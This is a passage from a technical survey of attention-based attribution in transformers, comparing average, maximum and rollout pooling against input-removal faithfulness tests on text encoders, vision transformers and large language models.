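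Pascual and colleagues also looked at heads that attend mainly to SEP. They concluded that BERT stores general context in this token, so a head that reads it collects information from the whole text. This conclusion is compatible with the view that heads attend to SEP when they have nothing to add, because Pascual and colleagues rescaled the contributions to each head's output to add up to 100%. Their measure therefore shows the output's composition but not its size. Rollout passes SEP's weight on to the words that SEP attended to, so it credits those words even if a head reads SEP in order to do nothing.

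### Heads that respond to specific content

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

Other heads might retrieve a name or a number in the same selective way. The usual argument for maximum pooling is that it finds these heads, since one sharp head is enough for a high score. But one sharp head can also give an irrelevant token a high score. For example, an apostrophe will score high in the row of the token that follows it, whatever the question is.

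Attention sinks make it easier for average pooling to pick out a token that only one head attends to strongly. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and a prompt has 500 tokens, and every head but one gives 80% of its weight to the sink and spreads the rest evenly. An ordinary token then has an average score of 0.0004. If the remaining head gives one of these tokens a weight of 0.9, it adds about 0.0009 to that token's score, more than tripling it. Without a sink, ordinary tokens would score 0.002, and the same head would raise that by less than half.

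Summing token scores over a sentence shrinks the advantage. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the other 19 add their background scores, so the retrieval head raises the total by only about 11%. Real heads also spread their attention less evenly than in this example, so differences in the background can hide an increase of that size.

Rollout loses rare heads almost entirely in a deep model. Averaging over 32 heads reduces a weight of 0.9 to 0.028, and mixing in the identity halves that. If the head is in the top layer, most of the remaining weight ends up on the attention sink after passing through the other 31 layers. If the head is in the first layer, nearly all paths from the readout position have moved to other positions by the time they reach that layer.

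### Near-uniform upper layers

Many upper layers attend almost only to the sink. Sanyal and colleagues found that in 22 of the last 24 layers of GPT-2 XL, every head's map was close to rank one, meaning that its rows were nearly multiples of a single row. In layer 30, which they plotted, almost all attention went to the first token. They report that the weights on other tokens in such maps are nearly uniform. In LLaMA-3 8B, the collapse to near rank one affected individual heads rather than whole layers, and occurred in about 500 of the 1,024 heads.

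Such a layer barely affects maximum pooling once the sink is removed from the map, because its even weights are smaller than any peak elsewhere. In average pooling, it adds roughly the same small amount to every token, which doesn't change the ranking but makes the map paler.

For rollout the effect depends on the mask. In a causal model, these layers send weight to the first token. In a model without a mask, let $U$ be a map in which all weights are equal. Then $k$ uniform layers on top of the others multiply the rollout matrix by

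$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} I + \tfrac{1}{2} U\right)^k = 2^{-k} I + \left(1 - 2^{-k}\right) U$$

If the top $k$ layers attend uniformly, rollout gives the readout position a share $2^{-k}$ of its own row from the layers below, and the rest is the average row of all positions. In Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer model, the top three layers were almost uniform, so the readout position's own share would be one eighth. The map would then mostly describe the average position instead of explaining the prediction.

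### Background patches

Image models have a similar pattern. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews findings that some tokens in vision transformers have unusually long vectors, and that vision-language models form sinks on image patches with little information. The first finding led researchers to add register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that don't belong to any patch and can hold this activity instead. Heat maps then look cleaner because the registers don't correspond to any part of the image. Leaving them out of the map doesn't remove their influence on rollout, however, because its paths can still pass from one patch to another through a register.

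A bright background patch is not always an error. Kim, Kang and colleagues repeatedly blocked random groups of image patches in LLaVA models and fitted a linear model to the results. Only some of the patches on the main object contributed to the answer, along with a few in the background. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the patches' contributions correlated at 0.70 with their weights in a combined attention map. But many patches with large weights were unnecessary, and the map alone didn't distinguish them from the useful ones.

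They applied the same method to individual heads, using 200 photographs, and found no significant correlation between how much a head attended to the image and how much it contributed. In the LLaVA models, early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. This is a problem for all three rules because none of them can give those heads less weight. It affects maximum pooling only indirectly, since that rule favours sharp peaks rather than heads with a large total weight on the image.

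### Mean and maximum maps side by side

*Image Compression using only Attention based Neural Networks* (Luka, Negrel and Picard, 2023) plots mean and maximum attention maps for the same model. The model compresses an image of 256 patches into 64 vectors, called image queries, which collect information from the patches through 12 layers of 12 heads. The maximum over all queries, layers and heads covered the whole image almost evenly. Such coverage is desirable in a compression model, which has to attend to every area at least once, but one would also expect it from taking the maximum of 9,216 maps.

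The maps of single queries allow a fairer comparison. The mean map for one query highlighted part of a roof. When Luka and colleagues rebuilt the picture without that query, the model reconstructed that part incorrectly, though with a plausible roof texture. For another query, the mean map highlighted a consistent location across different sections of a photograph, while the maximum map highlighted different areas in each section and was harder to interpret. Luka and colleagues interpret the mean as showing where a query attends throughout the process and the maximum as showing everywhere it attended at least once.

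The roof example is a rare removal test of a pooled map. It supports the mean map as a guide to which area a query encodes. It doesn't show that the mean map is better than the maximum map, because the maximum map had no comparable test and the part removed was an internal vector rather than an image patch.

Tools for image classifiers mostly draw rollout maps. In the tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, Gosthipaty and Paul (2022) average the heads and keep all the weights. They conclude that the model focuses on the salient parts of the image and that the DeiT model has the best rollout plot. Both conclusions are based on how the maps look, so they concern plausibility.

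The Hugging Face app described earlier also lets users fuse heads by maximum and discard the smallest 90% of weights. This combination tends to produce high contrast, but not necessarily on the object. About 3,900 weights remain per layer. A background patch that receives a large weight from every position accounts for 197 of them, so 20 such patches could account for them all. Fusing by maximum makes this more likely, because only one head per position needs to attend to the patch.

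### Models trained to avoid sinks

Qiu and colleagues largely removed sinks by adding a gate after the attention step. The gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's state. With the most effective version, the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use this design.

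The next table lists several versions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column uses the formula to calculate the first token's rollout score in a 32-layer model, assuming the same share in every row.

| Gate | First-token share | Perplexity | Rollout score of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 | 99.98% |
| Separate value for each channel of each head | 4.8% | 5.76 | 54% |
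| One value per head | 7.3% | 5.79 | 70% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 | 99.5% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 | 99.8% |

Gating nearly solves the display problem for average pooling. It helps rollout much less, because even a share of 4.8% adds up over 32 layers. Its effect on maximum pooling is harder to predict. Qiu and colleagues observed that in the final layer, the gate strengthened the model's existing tendency to attend to individual tokens, so this layer may supply many of the highest scores.

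Gating also makes idle heads harder to recognize in the attention map. Without a gate, an idle head is visible because its weight is on the sink. A gated head can be idle while spreading its attention over ordinary words, because the gate sets its output close to zero. All three rules still count those words in full. This probably happens often, since the average gate value was only 0.116 in the most effective version. If there is one gate value per head, multiplying the head's row by that value before pooling fixes the problem. If each channel has its own value, a single factor can only approximate the gate.

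*Abstention and Noise Filtering* adds a learned phantom position that heads can attend to instead of a real token. This cut the first token's share of attention from 6.0% to 0.5%. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than 1, and the shortfall shows how idle the head is. Rescaling each row before pooling would discard that information here too.

Gating also lowers the first-token share in smaller models. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, trained models with 410 million parameters and found a share of 8.4% without a gate and 1.3% with one. There is less evidence on very long inputs. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the gating results stop at 128,000 tokens.

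### Whether the sink matters to the computation

Leaving a sink out of a map may not be harmless, even if the sink contributes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they prevent heads from mixing information between tokens when there is no need to. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the beginning marker.

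They also trained small models in which this marker always came first. Removing it eliminated the sink and raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. The models had never seen text without the marker, so some of this increase may come from the unfamiliar input. In models trained without a fixed marker, whichever token came first became the sink, and adding or removing a marker changed the loss by only 0.01. These models need some token to act as the sink, but it hardly matters which one.

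In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), removing single heads with high first-token scores had very little effect on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This seems to support the opposite view, but the experiment removed heads rather than their sinks. An idle head writes almost nothing, so removing it changes little. If its sink is removed instead, the head has to put its attention on other tokens and starts to write.

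The gated models fit this explanation. They predict text better than the baseline despite their weak sinks, so a strong sink isn't essential if heads have another way to add little to the output. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that a gate replaces the sink only if it responds to the current state of the text. Gates that depended only on a token's position or identity left strong sinks in place.

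*BOS Summary* cites a stronger claim, that sinks encode global information that shapes the model's output. In a causal model that always starts with the same marker, a sink on that marker can't hold information about the particular prompt, because the marker attends only to itself and so has the same vectors for every prompt. A sink later in the text or on an image patch can hold such information, so excluding it from a map is riskier than excluding the marker.

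## Input-removal experiments on text encoders and vision transformers

### Text encoders

Abnar and Zuidema published rollout together with a removal test. The model was their six-layer verb predictor, which has eight heads per layer and was right 96% of the time. In each of 2,000 test sentences, they replaced every token in turn with a token that stands for unknown words, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then calculated the rank correlation between these removal effects and the CLS row of each map, layer by layer:

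| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow beat raw attention by a wide margin. The gap was smaller when the methods were compared against input gradients, where raw attention scored 0.46, rollout 0.54 and flow 0.61.

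"Raw attention" here means the head-averaged map of one layer, so the experiment compares rollout with single layers but not with the average or maximum over all layers. Layer 1 did about as well as rollout, scoring 0.69, probably because its columns still stand for single words.

In the first column, the correlation drops from 0.69 for raw attention to 0.32 for rollout, which is odd because after one layer the two differ only by the identity matrix. Adding this matrix raises the weight of CLS on itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The correlation probably drops because Abnar and Zuidema included CLS in the ranking, where the identity matrix pushes it to the top. In a sentence with ten positions, moving the lowest-ranked one to the top reduces a perfect correlation to 0.45. The boost to CLS fades in later layers, so part of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 may not come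 from tracing words more accurately.

They also tried the three maps on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. This test used 100 sentences and compared the maps only with gradients. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. With so few sentences, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, and all three are too low to be very useful.

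A larger test on BERT favoured the last layer. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, masked the highest-scoring tokens and measured the average fall in the model's confidence, so higher is better:

| Dataset | Last-layer attention | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.374 | 0.337 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.354 | 0.334 |
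| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.376 | 0.244 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.447 | 0.437 |

The last layer did better on log-odds on all five datasets. Song and colleagues also list a "random" baseline, which beats both maps in every comparison. This baseline is their own gradient-based method with randomly chosen heads, not a random map, so the chance level for these figures is unknown.

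In *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022) tested average pooling with input removal. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT on seven datasets. To combine attention maps across heads, they took the mean, multiplied the maps or picked a single head. They had the same options for layers, and four ways of reading token scores off the final matrix. For BERT's 12 layers of 12 heads, this makes 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 maps per text. Their baseline, the CLS row of the mean over all heads and layers, is average pooling.

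To score a map, they replaced each token with the unknown-word token and recorded the fall $e_i$ in the label's probability. If $r_i$ is the token's rank in the map and $S$ the number of tokens, the score for a map with only positive values is

$$\text{RFT} = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{e_i}{r_i}$$

This is highest when the tokens with the largest effects come first. They preferred replacement to deletion because deletion disturbs the attention between the remaining tokens. In their example, the weight between "metric" and "amazing" rose from 0.07 to 0.12 when the word "is" was deleted, but only to 0.08 when it was replaced.

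By this measure, average pooling on BERT was about as good as LIME and somewhat worse than integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Average pooling had an average rank of 7.7 among ten methods, compared with 7.9 for LIME and 6.7 for integrated gradients. The other seven methods were variants of Mylonas and colleagues' own approach. LIME was at a disadvantage on film reviews, which averaged 388 tokens, because they gave it only 200 altered copies of each review to learn from.

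Choosing a different combination for each dataset usually helped little, raising the score from 0.455 to 0.465 on hate speech and from 0.132 to 0.137 on film reviews. The score rose much more, from 0.246 to 0.453, on a set of sentence pairs that either agree or contradict each other. Choosing a combination for each text raised that score further to 0.636, but the search used the same metric as the evaluation, so it could not have done worse than the baseline.

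### Image classifiers

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested rollout on maps that show where the defective chips are on silicon wafers. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer from scratch to sort the maps into nine classes, such as "scratch" and "edge ring". The model cuts each 64-by-64-pixel map into 256 patches. They set pixels to zero in order of their score and tracked the probability of the predicted class, using 198 wafers for each of three training runs.

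They repeated the test on MVTec AD, a set of product photographs, with a transformer of the same type. This one came pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they fine-tuned it to tell good products from defective ones. Here they used 200 photographs of defective products and a single training run. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better:

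| Order of removal | Wafers | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not reported |
| Random | 0.480 | not reported |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

Grad-CAM weights a layer's internal features by the gradient of the class score. RISE blacks out random parts of the image, here 4,000 times, and averages the masks weighted by the model's confidence. (On the wafers, the first two figures are averages over three training runs and the others come from one run, in which rollout scored 0.221.)

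On the wafers, rollout did far better than chance and clearly better than last-layer attention. Removing the 10% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.49 on average. The paper's main comparison, between rollout on the transformer and Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks, is less informative. Grad-CAM's deletion areas were 0.495 and 0.525, no better than removing pixels in random order, so almost any useful map would have beaten it.

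Jia and colleagues explain the wafer results with their native-readout hypothesis, that an explanation is more faithful the more directly it uses the parts of the model that carry information to the decision. In a vision transformer, these parts are the attention maps. RISE is a problem for any strong version of the hypothesis, because it did better than rollout on both datasets without using anything inside the model. They accept this and treat the hypothesis as a guide to which method suits which model, not as a guarantee.

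RISE has an advantage in this test because it finds important pixels by blacking them out, which is also how the test removes them. RISE is also sensitive to its settings. With finer masks, its deletion area on 50 of the product photographs rose to between 0.91 and 0.99, which is worse than rollout's.

Nobody reported a random order for the photographs, but the insertion curve helps show how good 0.770 is. Deleting a random 30% of an image leaves the same kind of image as inserting a random 70%, so a random order gives equal deletion and insertion areas if both use the same fill. On the wafers, a random order gave 0.480 for both. Rollout's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 0.48 on the wafers but by only 0.085 on the photographs, so it probably beats chance on the photographs, though not by much.

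The same check casts doubt on the finding in *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) that rollout was more faithful than Grad-CAM in a network that outlines foot ulcers and has a transformer at its centre. The effect was small (a standardised difference of 0.15 over 200 images). In a sample of 50 images, the deletion area was 0.0184 for rollout and 0.0203 for Grad-CAM, and the insertion area was 0.0101 for both. The insertion area should be higher than the deletion area, so both maps may have been worse than a random order.

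### Which heads and layers to pool

Standard rollout averages the heads and uses every layer. Two studies of image classifiers suggest that it can be better to do neither.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There Is More to Attention*, worked with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. Their method, RFEM, is a form of rollout with statistical filtering:

1. For each head number, multiply the maps of that head through all the layers, with the identity matrix added.
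2. In each of the 12 results, set every value that lies at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean to 1, and all other values to 0.
3. Add up the results, weighting each head by the largest value it had before step 2.

They tested it on MexCulture, photographs of Mexican buildings in four architectural classes, and on 1,000 images from SALICON, which shows everyday scenes with several objects. The table gives the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) and the insertion curve (higher is better):

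| Method | MexCulture, deletion | MexCulture, insertion | SALICON, deletion | SALICON, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.345 | 0.848 | 0.324 | 0.517 |
| RFEM | 0.323 | 0.867 | 0.323 | 0.518 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.323 | 0.518 |
| RFEM with gradients | 0.282 | 0.878 | 0.321 | 0.518 |
| AttnLRP | 0.315 | 0.552 | 0.312 | 0.515 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.414 | 0.820 | 0.324 | 0.518 |

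AttnLRP passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the inputs. On the buildings, filtering improved rollout slightly and adding gradients improved it more. On SALICON, the methods' scores barely differ.

Ayyar and colleagues also used 5,000 ImageNet images. Their metric was the area for removing the least important patches first minus the area for removing the most important first. RFEM scored 8.05 and beat plain rollout. A random map scored 0.02, and a map that marks the centre of the image scored 1.26. The centre map is a useful control because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the middle.

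RFEM differs from rollout in three ways, so we can't tell from these results which change helped. The researchers varied only the threshold and found that a $K$ between 0.5 and 1 worked best. They weighted heads by their maximum to favour those with strong responses, but did not compare this with other weights.

In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) studied layers instead of heads. They tested two ImageNet classifiers, EVA Large and a ViT Base with 8×8-pixel patches, on 5,000 images, and a third model that classifies bone X-rays as normal or abnormal on 2,000 images. They removed patches from the input instead of painting over them, and kept the position encodings of the remaining patches. In deletion and insertion tests, they measured accuracy and the probability of the correct class.

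Their proposal, PLUS, replaces the product over layers with a sum. It applies an attribution method to the part of the network from layer $l$ upwards, for every $l$, and adds up the resulting maps. For attention weights, this seems to amount to average pooling. SkipPLUS does the same but starts at the middle layer. Mehri and colleagues report, using radar charts, that both changes improved the attention-based methods on all metrics, and they chose SkipPLUS as the best way to pool plain attention for their final comparison. If PLUS does amount to average pooling, their experiment is the most direct removal test of average pooling against rollout on image models, and average pooling did better, especially when restricted to the upper half of the network.

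They blame rollout's poor results partly on vanishing attributions, since multiplying many small numbers gives almost zero. This happened when they used rollout to combine ALTI maps, which describe each layer by something other than attention weights and set negative values to zero. On ViT Base, the combined maps were almost entirely blank and did worse than random. But attributions can't all vanish in plain attention rollout, because its rows always sum to 1. A more likely problem for plain rollout is noise from the early layers, which they saw when they started another method, DecompX, from different depths.

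In Abnar and Zuidema's small text model, however, layer 1 was the best single layer. Perhaps this is because a word such as "key" already determines whether the verb is singular, while a patch of 8 by 8 pixels rarely identifies an object. If so, skipping the early layers could improve attribution for images but worsen it for short texts.

Neither study isolates the effect of head fusion. A search found no experiment that compares the mean, maximum and minimum over heads in a vision transformer with everything else held fixed. The closest experiment on text is by Mylonas and colleagues, who compared the mean over heads with the product and with single heads, but not with the maximum or minimum. They counted which combinations best matched the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. The best match used the mean in 27% of cases and the product in 1%, while an even split among the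 14 options would give each about 7%. These figures measure plausibility, though, and the tests of removal effects don't report the head operations separately.

The missing experiment would take little compute. For an image of 196 patches, measuring the effect of removing each patch takes 197 runs of the model, and one can then compare any number of fusion rules against the same measurements. Until someone does this, the choice between mean and maximum fusion in a rollout tool is based on how the maps look.

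### Why rollout wins on some encoders and loses on others

Several of these experiments compared rollout with last-layer attention on the same model:

| Model | Layers | Training | Metric | Last layer | Rollout | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb prediction | 6 | From scratch | Rank correlation | 0.29 | 0.71 | Rollout |
| Wafers | 12 | From scratch | Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.211 | Rollout |
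| Product photographs | 12 | Pretrained | Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.857 | 0.770 | Rollout |
| BERT on SST-2 | 12 | Pretrained | Fall in confidence | 0.374 | 0.337 | Last layer |
| BERT on Yelp | 12 | Pretrained | Fall in confidence | 0.376 | 0.244 | Last layer |

Depth alone doesn't explain the pattern, since BERT and the wafer model both have 12 layers. Depth may matter more in larger models. *GLIMPSE* (2025) tested a large vision-language model and found that rollout performed much worse than raw attention. When the test removed up to 30% of the image patches, the deletion area (lower is better) was 0.901 for rollout and 0.723 for raw attention.

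Training seems to explain the difference better. Rollout's advantage was clearest on the two models trained from scratch for one narrow task, where the attention in every layer was learned for that task. A pretrained model keeps attention patterns from its earlier training, such as BERT's heavy weights on SEP, and rollout multiplies them all into the map. The last layer is closest to the output and has probably adapted most to the new task. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that, for their product photographs, the pretrained attention only partly matches what the fine-tuned model uses. This explanation is still a conjecture, because nobody has trained the same architecture both from scratch and from a pretrained model and compared the maps.

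The readout position may also matter. It can't explain the differences between the models in the table, which all use a CLS token, but some image models have none. The Swin Transformer, for example, computes attention within small windows, merges patches between stages and averages all positions at the end. Jia and colleagues did not apply rollout to it for this reason. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, did apply a gradient-weighted rollout to a Swin model and to three models with a CLS token, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans. Grad-CAM did better than this rollout on all four models, so the lack of a CLS token can't be the main reason for the gap. But Grad-CAM was no better than random on the wafer transformer, so any general ranking of the two methods is doubtful.

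Rollout's lack of class specificity matters little if the image contains one object, and a lot if it contains two. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) tested both cases by masking 196 patches one at a time. Its score is the area for removing the least important patches first minus the area for removing the most important first, so higher is better:

| Images | Rollout | LRP | AGCAM | BiCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
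| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.369 | 0.382 |
| VOC, two classes per image | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.427 | 0.463 |
| COCO, two classes per image | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

LRP, like AttnLRP, passes the output score back through the layers. BiCAM is the paper's own method. Rollout reached 79% of LRP's score on ImageNet but only 37% and 45% on images with two classes. This drop would be expected if rollout highlights both objects when only one supports the class in question.

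It also suggests why rollout did so well on the wafers. Because rollout rows converge in deep models, the map mostly shows what the whole image attended to. On a wafer, the defects are nearly the only thing worth attending to, so this coincides with what the answer depends on. Where it doesn't, rollout does worse. For wafers without a defect pattern, its deletion area was 0.593, against 0.073 for wafers with a cluster of defects in the centre. (Part of that difference comes from the model, because removing pixels from a wafer without defects gives it little reason to change its answer.)

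The choice of perturbation can matter as much as the choice of map. When Jia and colleagues blurred the wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's deletion area rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Rollout dropped from first to third among the four pairings of model and method, and Grad-CAM on one of the convolutional networks came first at 0.559. They argue that zero is the right fill for wafers because it is the background value, and that blurring a compact cluster of defects can leave enough of it for the model to recognise. This is plausible, but they did not test blurring pixels in a random order, so it is unclear whether rollout still beat chance.

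Image transformers also cope well with missing patches. Mehri and colleagues found that a random patch order therefore did very well on insertion, because the model soon recognised the image whichever patches came first, but poorly on deletion, because many patches had to be removed before the model's answer changed. A good insertion score for rollout on such a model is weak evidence unless the score for a random order is reported with it.

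## Input-removal experiments on large language models

Language models are usually deeper than the encoders discussed so far, and their causal mask tilts rollout towards the start of the prompt. Both should hurt rollout, and it does tend to do badly in removal tests. Two studies of average pooling seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measured quite different things. Chlenski and colleagues found that it explained well under 1% of the variation in removal effects on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, found that it beat integrated gradients in ten of eleven tests.

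### Average attention as a baseline

Average attention first appeared in this kind of test as a baseline for new methods. *ContextCite* (2024) attributes an answer to the sentences of its context by fitting a linear model to the effects of leaving out random sets of them. Its attention baseline averages the attention weights over all heads and layers, then sums them over every pair of a sentence token and an answer token. This baseline did well for some language models and badly for others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later learned a weight for each head instead of averaging.

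*AttriBoT* (2024), a set of methods for estimating removal effects with less computation, has a similar baseline that sums attention over all heads and layers. *AttnTrace* (2025), which looks for the texts in a long context that led to a given output, uses a baseline that divides the attention on each text by its number of tokens, so that longer texts don't automatically score higher. It reports that this baseline still did not perform well.

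### Three rules on the same models

Chlenski and colleagues computed all three pooling rules on the same models. They wanted to know when an open model can be used to explain a closed one, so their main comparisons are between models. They collected attention maps and removal effects from five open models (Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). They collected only removal effects from six hosted models in the Llama, GPT and Gemini families.

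In each BoolQ prompt, the researchers deleted every sentence in turn, including the instructions and the question. This gave 27,516 removals from 3,270 prompts, or about eight per prompt. They then compared the removal effects with the pooled attention from the last token to each sentence. The next table gives the median share of the variation in one model's removal effects that another model's attention explained:

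| Benchmark | Average | Maximum | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, whole sentences | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| BoolQ, single words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| WinoGrande (fill a blank with one of two options) | 1.8% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| ANLI (does a statement follow from a text?), three rounds | 1.1–1.6% | 1.0–1.5% | 0.8–1.1% |
| RACE (four-way reading comprehension) | 4.4% | 5.3% | 1.5% |

(ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, so their figures come from a generalisation of $r^2$ and aren't directly comparable with the others.)

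None of the three pooling rules stands out, even though rollout scores are very different from average and maximum scores. This difference would be expected if rollout over many layers counts mostly indirect links.

The attention scores were also similar across models. Among the open models, even the least similar pair shared 75% of the variation in average scores, 64% in maximum scores and 51% in rollout scores. The smallest Qwen model's predictions differed from those of all the others, but it attended to much the same sentences.

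This stability suggests a problem with rollout. Chlenski and colleagues sorted the prompts by how confident the Qwen models were. The agreement between two models' removal effects within a prompt rose from 27% in the least confident fifth to 61% in the most confident, while the agreement between their rollout scores stayed at about 96%. The models' outputs depend more on the same sentences when the models are confident, and rollout scores don't reflect this.

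Noise can't explain the low figures in the table, because removal effects hardly changed between runs. The design of the comparison is a more likely explanation.

### Would a model's own attention do better?

A model's attention might predict its own removal effects better than another model's. We can work out how much better. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two models' attention scores, and $c$ the correlation between the first model's attention and the second model's removal effects. The correlation $w$ between the second model's attention and its own removal effects must then satisfy

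$$\rho c - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-c^2)} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \rho c + \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(1-c^2)}$$

For average pooling on BoolQ, the median values across pairs of open models are $\rho^2 = 0.904$ and $c^2 = 0.005$. If we treat these medians as describing one typical pair, $w^2$ can be at most 14%. The limit for maximum pooling and rollout is about 18%.

The limit could be reached only if the small part of the attention scores specific to one model lined up perfectly with that model's removal effects, which would be a strange coincidence. If that part is unrelated to the removal effects, then $w = c/\rho$, and average pooling explains 0.6% within a model instead of 0.5% between models. Chlenski and colleagues also plotted every measure against every other for the four Qwen models, and concluded that predicting removal effects from any of the attention scores is unreliable. So the switch between models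 probably makes little difference.

### The problem of signs

The signs of the effects matter far more. On BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues measured the log-odds of "true" over "false", whichever answer the model gave. If the passage shows that the answer is "false", deleting the decisive sentence raises these log-odds, so the sentence gets a large negative effect, but its attention score is still positive.

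To see how much this matters, imagine a perfect map of importance that gives every sentence exactly the size of its effect. Suppose also that every sentence supports the correct answer, and that effects are equally large for both answers. About 62% of the BoolQ answers are "true", so the average sign $m$ of the effects is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. If the sizes have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of the signed variation that the map explains is

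$$r^2 = \frac{m^2 \sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (1 - m^2)\mu^2} \;\le\; m^2 \approx 0.06$$

Even this ideal map would explain at most 6%. A result of 0.2% therefore shows that attention doesn't indicate which answer a sentence favours, which we already knew because attention is never negative. The result is much weaker evidence about whether attention picks out the sentences that matter.

An appendix to the study repeats the comparison with unsigned effects, again using one model's attention to predict another model's removal effects:

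| Rule | Signed, all parts | Unsigned, all parts | Unsigned, passage only | Unsigned, passage only, length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2% | 19.9% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Maximum | 0.2% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| Rollout | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

By contrast, these figures show that average and maximum pooling give some information about which sentences matter, while rollout gives very little. On passage sentences, average pooling does only slightly better than maximum pooling.

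Without the instructions and the question, the share for average pooling drops from 19.9% to 13.6%, partly because the question gets the most attention and also has the largest effect. Leaving them out makes almost no difference for maximum pooling.

Summing attention over the tokens of a sentence doesn't explain the low figures either. Summing slightly raises the pooling rules' figures, since controlling for length lowers all three for passage sentences. The single-word test also suggests that summing isn't the cause, because most words are only one or two tokens, leaving little to sum, and the signed figures are just as low as those for sentences.

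For unsigned effects, the switch between models adds more uncertainty. By the same formula, average pooling could explain from 2 to 49% of the variation within a model, taking all parts of the prompt together. The simple correction, $w = c/\rho$, gives about 22% for average pooling, 14% for maximum pooling and 5% for rollout.

Single-sentence removal is itself an imperfect measure on this benchmark. It suits "true" answers, which usually depend on one sentence that states the fact, but a "false" answer often depends on what the passage omits, and deleting a sentence cannot reveal that.

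Chlenski and colleagues used removal effects in Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which passage sentence would most influence hosted models. On the third of prompts where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, Qwen's top sentence matched the hosted model's 80 to 90% of the time when Qwen answered "true", depending on the hosted model, but only 53 to 68% of the time when it answered "false".

In the same test, a crude control that picked the passage sentence sharing the most words with the question found GPT-4o's top sentence in 63% of these prompts, compared with 82% for Qwen's removal effects and 29% for chance. The researchers didn't try pooled attention here, though this would be a fairer test of it than signed correlations. A pooled map would need to beat word overlap to be of much use.

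### Tests within one model

Jantsch and colleagues compared each model's attention with its output. They ranked the input tokens by their score and set the vectors of the top tokens to zero, recording the probability of the correct next token as they removed more. Then they did the reverse, keeping only the top tokens. The overall score is the area under the curve for keeping tokens minus the area under the curve for removing them, so higher is better.

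The experiments used three kinds of prompt. Known 1000 contains factual statements to complete, and the experiments included only those that the model completed correctly. SQuAD has questions about a paragraph, here only ones with answers of one or two words. IMDb has film reviews, here only short ones. For SQuAD and IMDb, the experiments removed tokens only from the paragraph or review.

| Prompts | Model | Random | Last layer | Average | Rollout | Integrated gradients |
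|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known 1000 | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 | 2.5 | 14.6 |
| | Llama 2 7B | 7.5 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 0.7 | 13.7 |
| | Qwen3 4B | 8.1 | 14.8 | 12.9 | −3.5 | 8.6 |
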